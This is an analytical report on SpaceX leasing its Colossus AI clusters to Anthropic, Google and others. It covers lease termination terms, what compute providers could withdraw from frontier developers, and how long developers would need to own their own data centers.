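SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic on May 3, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. The agreements gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX no longer needed for its own training. The Next Web reports that Anthropic immediately raised the usage limits for its coding tool and its Opus models. The deal soon covered part of Colossus 2 as well, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. If SpaceX runs short of chips for Grok there, it might want back some of those it rents to Anthropic.

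Renting out clusters quickly became a large business for SpaceX. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported that AI revenue had risen from $818 million to $2.56 billion in three months, with new cloud agreements contributing $1.6 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter, just over half of the company's total. AI revenue also includes Grok, the social network X and other products. Anthropic's full rent for three months is $3.75 billion, so it probably supplied about a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter.

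Renting out a cluster can be very profitable. Google is renting about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. If these are like the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, they and their share of the site cost SpaceX around $9 billion. Google's rent would cover that in about ten months, before electricity and other running costs.

Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk told SpaceX's engineers in November that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense. He also warned that renting out computers might earn more than developing new AI.

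### How firm Anthropic's lease is

SpaceX disclosed the price on May 20 in the filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity grew. Either company may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value over the full term, which assumes that neither company ends the agreements early.

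A week later, Musk described a much shorter commitment. He wrote on X that the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the computers back if computing power became very scarce.

The two descriptions differ mainly on the first six months. Under the filing's wording, SpaceX could apparently have given notice at any time, while Musk's version protected Anthropic for 180 days. Counting from May 3, that period ended on October 30, so the difference no longer matters much. Under either version, if SpaceX gave notice on December 5, 2026, Anthropic would have to leave by March 5, 2027.

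Most of the rent from SpaceX's cloud deals is not guaranteed, according to its accounts. The company reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, counting only the period in which neither side can cancel. That is about a sixth of the total of about $82 billion that the deals with Anthropic, Google and a smaller customer, Reflection AI, would be worth if they ran to the end.

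Ninety days' notice is still three times what AWS's standard agreement provides. It would give Anthropic time to copy its data and perhaps finish a training run, but probably not to replace more than 220,000 GPUs during the current shortage. Anthropic first used the capacity to raise its usage limits, so losing it might force the company to lower them again before it had to withdraw any product.

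### The other tenants

| Tenant | Monthly rent | Capacity | Length and exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Through May 2029, with 90 days' notice by either side |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | Through June 2029, with 90 days' notice by either side after December 31, 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Nvidia GB300s, number not given | Through 2029 |
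| Unnamed customer | $1.11 billion from December 1, 2026 | Not given | Not given |

*SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Google signed its contract with SpaceX on June 5. Google negotiated the right to leave, or to pay proportionately less for fewer chips, if SpaceX had not supplied all the GPUs by the end of October, a deadline that includes a month's grace. Neither company can invoke the ordinary termination clause until January 2027, so Google should have the machines until about the end of March.

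A cutoff would do Google little harm. If the chips it rents from SpaceX match those in the first part of Colossus 2, they equal about 278,000 H100s, or 6% of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. If SpaceX took them back, Google could also protect its own work by offering less computing power to its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

Reflection AI, a US startup that develops open-weight models, is a much smaller tenant, with a contract worth up to $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). It is probably more exposed to a cutoff than Google, because a young company has fewer machines of its own to fall back on and less bargaining power with other providers.

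SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, announced the fourth contract in September without naming the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) mentions speculation that it is OpenAI, but gives little evidence. The article also says SpaceX's contracts last about six months and let the company exit to take capacity back for Grok. These terms fit Musk's account of the Anthropic lease better than they fit the published end dates.

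Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, is in a different position because SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion. The two companies had already worked together to train Grok 4.5. Gerut's article lists the acquisition among the reasons AI revenue grew in the third quarter, which suggests that the purchase has closed. If so, Cursor's access to SpaceX's computers is an internal decision, like DeepMind's access to Google's.

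SpaceX's four outside tenants will pay more than $3.4 billion a month from December. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, and the GPUs Google rents alone take up roughly 540 megawatts, nearly two-fifths of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX reported at the end of June. SpaceX has added machines since then and aims for 5 to 10 gigawatts in 2027, so it could take on many more tenants without giving up its own training.

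Meta would gain the same kind of power over any developer it sold computing to. A tenth of the chips it owned at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, not far below Google's estimated share of SpaceX's machines. But Meta is short of computing power and rents heavily from other companies, so anything it sells leaves less for its own laboratory or has to come from what it rents. Selling would be much more attractive if Meta had a surplus.

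### Musk's claim that SpaceX can reclaim the computers

When SpaceX announced the Anthropic deal in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reports that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's filing describes only the right to leave on 90 days' notice.

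The contract could still contain something similar. Cloud companies, including AWS, often reserve the right to suspend a customer that creates a security risk or breaks their rules. Musk may have been describing such a clause in grander terms, but a rule against hacking or illegal use is much narrower than one against harming humanity.

Musk did not say who would decide whether Anthropic had caused such harm. Unless the contract names someone else, SpaceX would decide first, and Musk has unusual control over the company. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his shares let him decide shareholder votes, including the election of the board. Anthropic could challenge the decision in court, but the machines it rents might be off in the meantime.

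Musk's opinion of Anthropic has changed quickly. In February 2026, he called the company "evil" and "misanthropic". By May, he was saying that nobody there had set off his "evil detector". Gene Munster, an investor who spoke to Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years. Munster thought the wording of the provision mattered less than Musk being the one to apply it.

SpaceX can already stop serving Anthropic over a safety concern by ending the lease, which requires 90 days' notice but no reason. It would need evidence of harm to reclaim the computers under the right Musk claimed, but he mentioned no notice period.

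An emergency might require a cutoff in less than three months. SpaceX operates both Colossus sites, so its staff could lock Anthropic out the same day, even if the contract forbade it. The contract would matter afterward, when a court decided whether SpaceX had to restore access or pay damages. A clear harm clause would make SpaceX more willing to act at once, because it would face less risk of owing Anthropic damages.

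### Whether a rival should have this power

There is a reasonable safety argument for letting a competitor control a developer's access to computing power. Heim and colleagues worried that a cloud provider with a large investment in a developer might help the developer hide problems. Google, as a shareholder in Anthropic, would lose money if Anthropic's models had to shut down. SpaceX would lose rent if Anthropic stopped work, but its Grok models could gain customers, so SpaceX has less reason than Google to cover up a dangerous failure. SpaceX could also act much faster than the US government, which has no clear legal power to stop a training run.

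The same rivalry makes SpaceX a poor judge of whether there is a problem. It would have a motive to exaggerate a minor incident, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it acted out of real concern or to help itself. They would have more reason to doubt its motives if it then used the chips to train Grok. The cutoff might slow one developer's dangerous work while speeding up similar work at another.

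Like other providers, SpaceX probably wouldn't have good evidence of what happened inside Anthropic's systems. It could measure some activity from outside, such as when Anthropic starts a large training run. That information would be useful to a safety inspector, but also to a competitor planning its next release. Neither Musk's statement nor the published terms specifies whether SpaceX's model developers may see it.

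A cutoff by SpaceX alone would also be more effective at hurting Anthropic's business than at stopping a model that worried SpaceX. Removing enough capacity would make Anthropic's service slower or more expensive. But Anthropic also runs models on computers from Amazon and Google, so it could move a finished model to another provider's machines. The model would stop running only if every provider acted and Anthropic lacked enough machines of its own.

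SpaceX has a financial reason not to cut off Anthropic. One customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that it was Anthropic. The size of that share, about $1.5 billion, supports the inference because it is nearly all the revenue from the new cloud agreements that quarter. Cutting off Anthropic on a weak pretext would also give SpaceX's other tenants reason to leave or demand stronger contracts.

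But this restraint is weaker during a shortage. Within four months of signing Anthropic, SpaceX found another customer willing to pay $1.11 billion a month, so it might be able to fill Colossus 1 again quickly. It could also use the chips itself. Musk has given scarcity as a reason to take them back, whereas the harm he described may never happen. If Anthropic loses the machines, the reason is therefore more likely to be commercial.

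SpaceX could give notice and then offer a new lease at a higher price, which a tenant with nowhere else to go would probably pay. It could also ask for other concessions, such as early access to a model. Anthropic can threaten to leave on the same 90 days' notice, but that threat is weak as long as other companies are waiting for chips.

Anthropic has no equivalent power over SpaceX, which trains Grok on its own machines. If Grok behaved dangerously, Anthropic could refuse to renew its lease on SpaceX's cluster, but SpaceX would then have more chips. A system in which owners police their tenants would therefore leave the owners unchecked, even if they all acted in good faith.

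A better contract could keep some of the safety benefit. It could define the harm narrowly, have an independent expert review the evidence within days, and let the tenant retrieve its data. It could also bar SpaceX from using the reclaimed chips for its own models, or renting them out, until the review was over. SpaceX would then lose about $41 million a day in rent while the chips Anthropic had rented sat idle, which would discourage it from acting on weak evidence.

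## How many developers a cloud cutoff can still reach

At the end of 2025, cloud companies could have cut off nearly all the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the five largest frontier developers. The other three, Google, Meta and xAI, mostly used their own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for almost half of the five developers' computing power, and their share has probably grown since. Both are now planning their own sites. A developer starting from nothing would need more than three years to own a large cluster with a new grid connection, but it could have a small cluster running within months.

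### Who rents and who owns

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The table gives the central estimates, with 90% uncertainty intervals in parentheses.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | What outside providers could withdraw | Main outside providers |
|---|---|---|---|
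| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | Nearly all | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | Almost nothing | None until SpaceX in 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | Nearly all | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | About 9%, and more since | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | A tenth at most | Unclear |
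| Chinese developers | No figures by company | Whatever they rent | Chinese and foreign clouds |
| Mistral | Not published | Some | Fluidstack |
| Reflection AI | Not published | Probably most | SpaceX |

Meta's 9% is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Meta's reported cloud deals at a total of $7 to $8 billion a year, but most of that capacity had probably not started by the end of 2025. The central estimate is that Meta was renting 91,000 H100-equivalents, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to 279,000. Meta has signed much larger contracts since then. By the earlier estimate, losing every cloud provider in mid-2026 would have removed between a fifth and a half of its laboratory's computing power.

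SpaceXAI had about 550,000 of its H100-equivalents at the two Colossus sites, according to Epoch AI. It reportedly also owned or used smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia, so an outside company could have withdrawn at most about a tenth of SpaceXAI's total.

Chinese developers are harder to classify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone was using more than that. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed.

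An American cloud company could therefore cut off Chinese developers only from machines they rent outside China. Chinese cloud companies could cut off more of the machines that Chinese developers use. Alibaba and ByteDance run their own clouds, but a smaller developer such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, presumably rents from a company like them.

Mistral, a French developer, has started selling computing power, but it is also a customer of Fluidstack at a site near Paris. Newer laboratories mostly rent their computing power, as Reflection AI does from SpaceX. Poolside's trouble with its Texas campus suggests how hard it is for a small company to build its own data centers.

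### Counting by developer and by computing power

A cloud cutoff can reach two of the five largest AI developers, but that share depends on how many developers are counted. If the list included every startup that trains models, most would probably rent their computing power, and a cutoff would seem to reach nearly the whole industry. Counting developers also gives Reflection AI the same weight as OpenAI.

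OpenAI and Anthropic used 2.93 million of the five developers' 6.13 million H100-equivalents of computing power, or 48%. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers are independent, that share was probably between 40% and 57%. Adding the computing power Meta rented raises the share a cloud cutoff could reach from 48% to 49%.

The share also depends on which machines belong in the total:

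| What the total includes | OpenAI and Anthropic's share |
|---|---|
| The five largest developers, each counted once | 40% |
| The computing power those five used | 48% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's machines that run OpenAI's models | Up to 51% |
| The computing power those five used, plus all legally bought Chinese chips | 41% |
| All AI chips operating in the world | 18% |

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own machines. Epoch AI estimates that running the models this way takes up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI can't move those machines to research, which is a good reason to leave them out. The 41% is probably too low as a measure of frontier AI, because Chinese companies also use their chips for recommendations, advertising and other work.

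The 18% figure covers only the two frontier developers that rent nearly all their chips. A cloud cutoff could affect a far larger share of the world's chips, since banks, drug companies and small AI firms rent too. The figure is based on an assumed total of about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. That total is lower than the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by then because chips take weeks or months to install.

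The two developers would lose different kinds of work. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers. After a partial cutoff, Anthropic could therefore keep its products running by giving up research, at least for a while.

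### What one provider could withdraw alone

A cutoff reaches 48% only if every provider takes part. At the end of 2025, Amazon could have done the most damage to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 470,000 H100-equivalents at one Amazon campus in Indiana. A campus in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, would bring the total to as much as 700,000. Amazon could have withdrawn two-fifths to three-fifths of Anthropic's computing power, not counting the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from Amazon elsewhere.

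Anthropic has since added SpaceX, CoreWeave and Microsoft as providers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this deliberate use of several providers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has. A cutoff by any one of them would also do less harm now than a year ago.

OpenAI depends on some providers much more than others. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 20% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, so CoreWeave probably provided only a few percent of the computing OpenAI used.

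Oracle matters much more because it operates OpenAI's main training site, in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe built the site's eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to the data center directory Baxtel. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, at Abilene on Oracle's cloud, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), so Oracle could have stopped that training run by itself.

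Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave now rent computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A government that persuaded those four companies to cut off service could remove a large part of both developers' capacity at once. It would also need Oracle's cooperation to stop OpenAI completely, and SpaceX's and Fluidstack's to stop Anthropic.

### Whether ownership is rising

Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own about half of the hyperscalers' chips, and they rent out a large part of those to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also rents out many of its chips. The rise therefore shows that ownership is becoming more concentrated, not that AI developers are leaving the cloud, and it may have increased the amount of computing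 power that a few providers could withdraw.

xAI is the clearest case of a developer that moved from renting to owning. Epoch AI describes it as the only major independent AI developer that owned most of what it used before SpaceX bought it. Google and Meta never had to make that change.

Growth in the computing power that developers actually use doesn't match the pattern at xAI. In 2025, OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's 5.7-fold, while Google DeepMind's grew 3.8-fold. The DeepMind estimate for 2024 is little better than a guess, so this ranking could be wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rent, also grew faster than the world's total stock of AI chips, which roughly tripled.

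In May, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably quadruple their computing power in 2026. If they do, and the other three developers triple theirs, the two will have 55% of the five developers' total at the end of the year. Their growth would then have more than offset xAI's move to owning its data centers.

SpaceX has reversed part of that change by renting out Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise the share that a cutoff could reach from 48% to 53%.

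### Anthropic's dedicated sites

Anthropic is moving slowly toward owning its data centers. In November 2025, it announced data centers in Texas and New York "custom built" for its work, with sites due to open throughout 2026 (Anthropic, 2025). The five sites under construction for it have 1,428 megawatts of IT power in total, about as much as its whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Outside forecasts put Anthropic's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so even if all five sites were finished by then, they would supply only about a quarter of it.

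A dedicated site may also be within a provider's reach, since Fluidstack runs the machines at these five. In August 2026, Anthropic announced another venture, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers for Anthropic alone. Funds run by the investment firm Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC will own it. Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the announcement gave no budget, capacity, sites or dates.

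Anthropic may want to run some machines itself. Florida Statesman's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relays a June report by The Information that Anthropic was planning to lease data centers and operate them itself. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October stock market filing also included plans to set up its own data centers. If Anthropic's staff ran a leased site, the building's owner would be much less able to interfere than Fluidstack is.

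Anthropic's spending commitments suggest how much could change. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. The same filing lists $895 billion in total commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). The three cloud companies account for about 31% of that total.

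If 31% of Anthropic's computing power stayed with those cloud companies and Anthropic ran the rest itself, the share a cloud cutoff could reach would fall from 48% to about 34% in the December 2025 figures. This is an optimistic case for Anthropic, because dollars don't translate directly into chips and much of the remaining money goes to sites that other companies operate. Anthropic is also unlikely to leave the cloud companies soon, because it has made large commitments to them.

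### OpenAI's retreat from owning data centers

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan to build data centers with Oracle and SoftBank. Its employees spent much of that year looking for sites for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. But OpenAI could not get financing on competitive terms, according to a Tom's Hardware summary of a report by The Information.

The Information first reported, from two people familiar with the changes, that OpenAI had given up its plans to build and own data centers (The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*). The Financial Times later reported much the same, and Tom's Hardware, drawing on that report, wrote that OpenAI now preferred long-term leases (republished by EMSNow). OpenAI also paused its British Stargate project in April 2026, citing regulation and energy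 costs (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026)).

On April 29, OpenAI wrote that "our strategy has not changed" and called its approach "intentionally partner-centric", though it acknowledged that its financing and partnerships might evolve. This statement is compatible with the reports, because OpenAI was describing its aim of getting more computing power, while the reports were about who would own that power.

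By July, OpenAI was again developing a site itself. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) announced Project Camellia, a data center near Savannah, Georgia, that is due to receive 3.2 gigawatts of power in phases between 2028 and 2032. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* (Constantin, 2026) calls it the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself. Uday Ruddarraju, the executive now in charge of that operation, ran infrastructure at xAI until July 2025, so OpenAI has someone with experience building an owned cluster.

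OpenAI may not own all of Camellia. In July the company had not settled the financing or the operating model. The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre, and a charm offensive* reported that OpenAI was looking for partners to share the cost.

In August, OpenAI went back to leasing for an even larger project, agreeing to lease about 8 gigawatts of IT power in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center. The lease lasts 20 years, and OpenAI will pay for each part only once it is available. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI leaves and SB Energy has to sell the site for less than it is worth (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI could not easily have gotten similar backing for a data center it owned.

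OpenAI's latest position allows for both approaches. On November 5, it promised to cover electricity costs at future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). OpenAI would have little reason to make this promise if it had ruled out ownership. But Camellia's 3.2 gigawatts would support only 2.1 to 2.7 gigawatts of IT power. Even if OpenAI owned all of Camellia, the site would provide at most a quarter of the combined capacity in Georgia and Ohio.

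The original reports were therefore right that OpenAI had given up on owning most of its data centers, but it has not given up on ownership entirely. At Camellia, it would also depend on an outside supplier, since its contract lets Georgia Power cut deliveries by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third of the site's power, when demand is high.

### How long a renter would need to become an owner

A developer with enough money can order chips, arrange power and prepare a building at the same time. The total wait is therefore the longest of those three, plus commissioning:

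*total time = max(chips, power, building) + commissioning*

The table applies this to five cases, with times in months from December 2026. The waits come from the earlier estimates for each part, and the commissioning times assume that a new team needs one to three months to commission a small cluster.

| Case | Chips | Power | Building | Commissioning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, 100 MW, new grid connection | 12 | 36 to 60 | 24 to 36 | 3 to 6 | 39 to 66 |
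| Newcomer, 1 GW, on-site gas | 12 to 24 | 36 or more | 24 to 36 | 3 to 6 | 39 or more |
| Site under way, first power in 2028 | 12 | 13 to 25 | Ready with the power | 1 to 2 | 14 to 27 |
| Small cluster, 20 MW, new grid connection | 12 | 6 to 24 | 5 to 12 | 1 to 3 | 13 to 27 |
| Small cluster, leased hall and used chips | 1 to 3 | Already there | 3 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 9 |

Getting chips sooner would not help a newcomer that wants 100 megawatts unless its site starts on engines or a partial grid connection, because power otherwise takes at least two years longer to get than chips.

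The third case resembles Camellia, if OpenAI ends up owning it. OpenAI is already a major Nvidia customer, so chips are unlikely to cause the longest delay. Anthropic has a similar opportunity in Kentucky, where the 401 megawatts it is leasing from TeraWulf will arrive across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could own the chips there without owning the building.

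A large company may be able to shorten its wait for generators by taking over another company's orders. Anthropic got its 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators this way from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas power supplier. Stan reports that OnePWR had placed the orders about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. This may have saved Anthropic up to two years compared with placing a new order.

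A deal like this wouldn't necessarily cut the total time by two years. If it cut a newcomer's wait for a gigawatt of power from 36 months to 12, a conventional building would still take 24 to 36 months, and the total would be 27 to 42. To save more time, the developer would also have to build as fast as SpaceX or find a suitable existing building.

When all three waits are short, the total can be as little as seven and a half months, which is how long xAI needed at Colossus 2. The commissioning times also seem realistic for experienced operators. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

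The estimates could still be too low for a newcomer, because Nvidia gives priority to buyers that already have a site and funding. If a developer had to secure a building before ordering from Nvidia, the two waits would only partly overlap, so the total would be longer. The table also leaves out the time needed to raise the money, which can be long.

Renting data centers is much faster to arrange than building them. OpenAI said in April 2026 that its partners had added more than 3 gigawatts to its planned US capacity in 90 days. Much of that capacity will take years to build, but OpenAI didn't have to find the sites or raise the construction money itself. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic keep renting while they plan their own data centers.

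Even the quickest case in the table takes longer than the 90 days' notice in Anthropic's SpaceX contract, and it would provide only a small fraction of the computing power that Anthropic or OpenAI uses. OpenAI's first self-developed site won't have power before 2028. Anthropic might run some of its own machines sooner, but it will still depend heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. So at the end of 2027, a cloud cutoff will almost certainly still be able to reach most of both companies' computing power.
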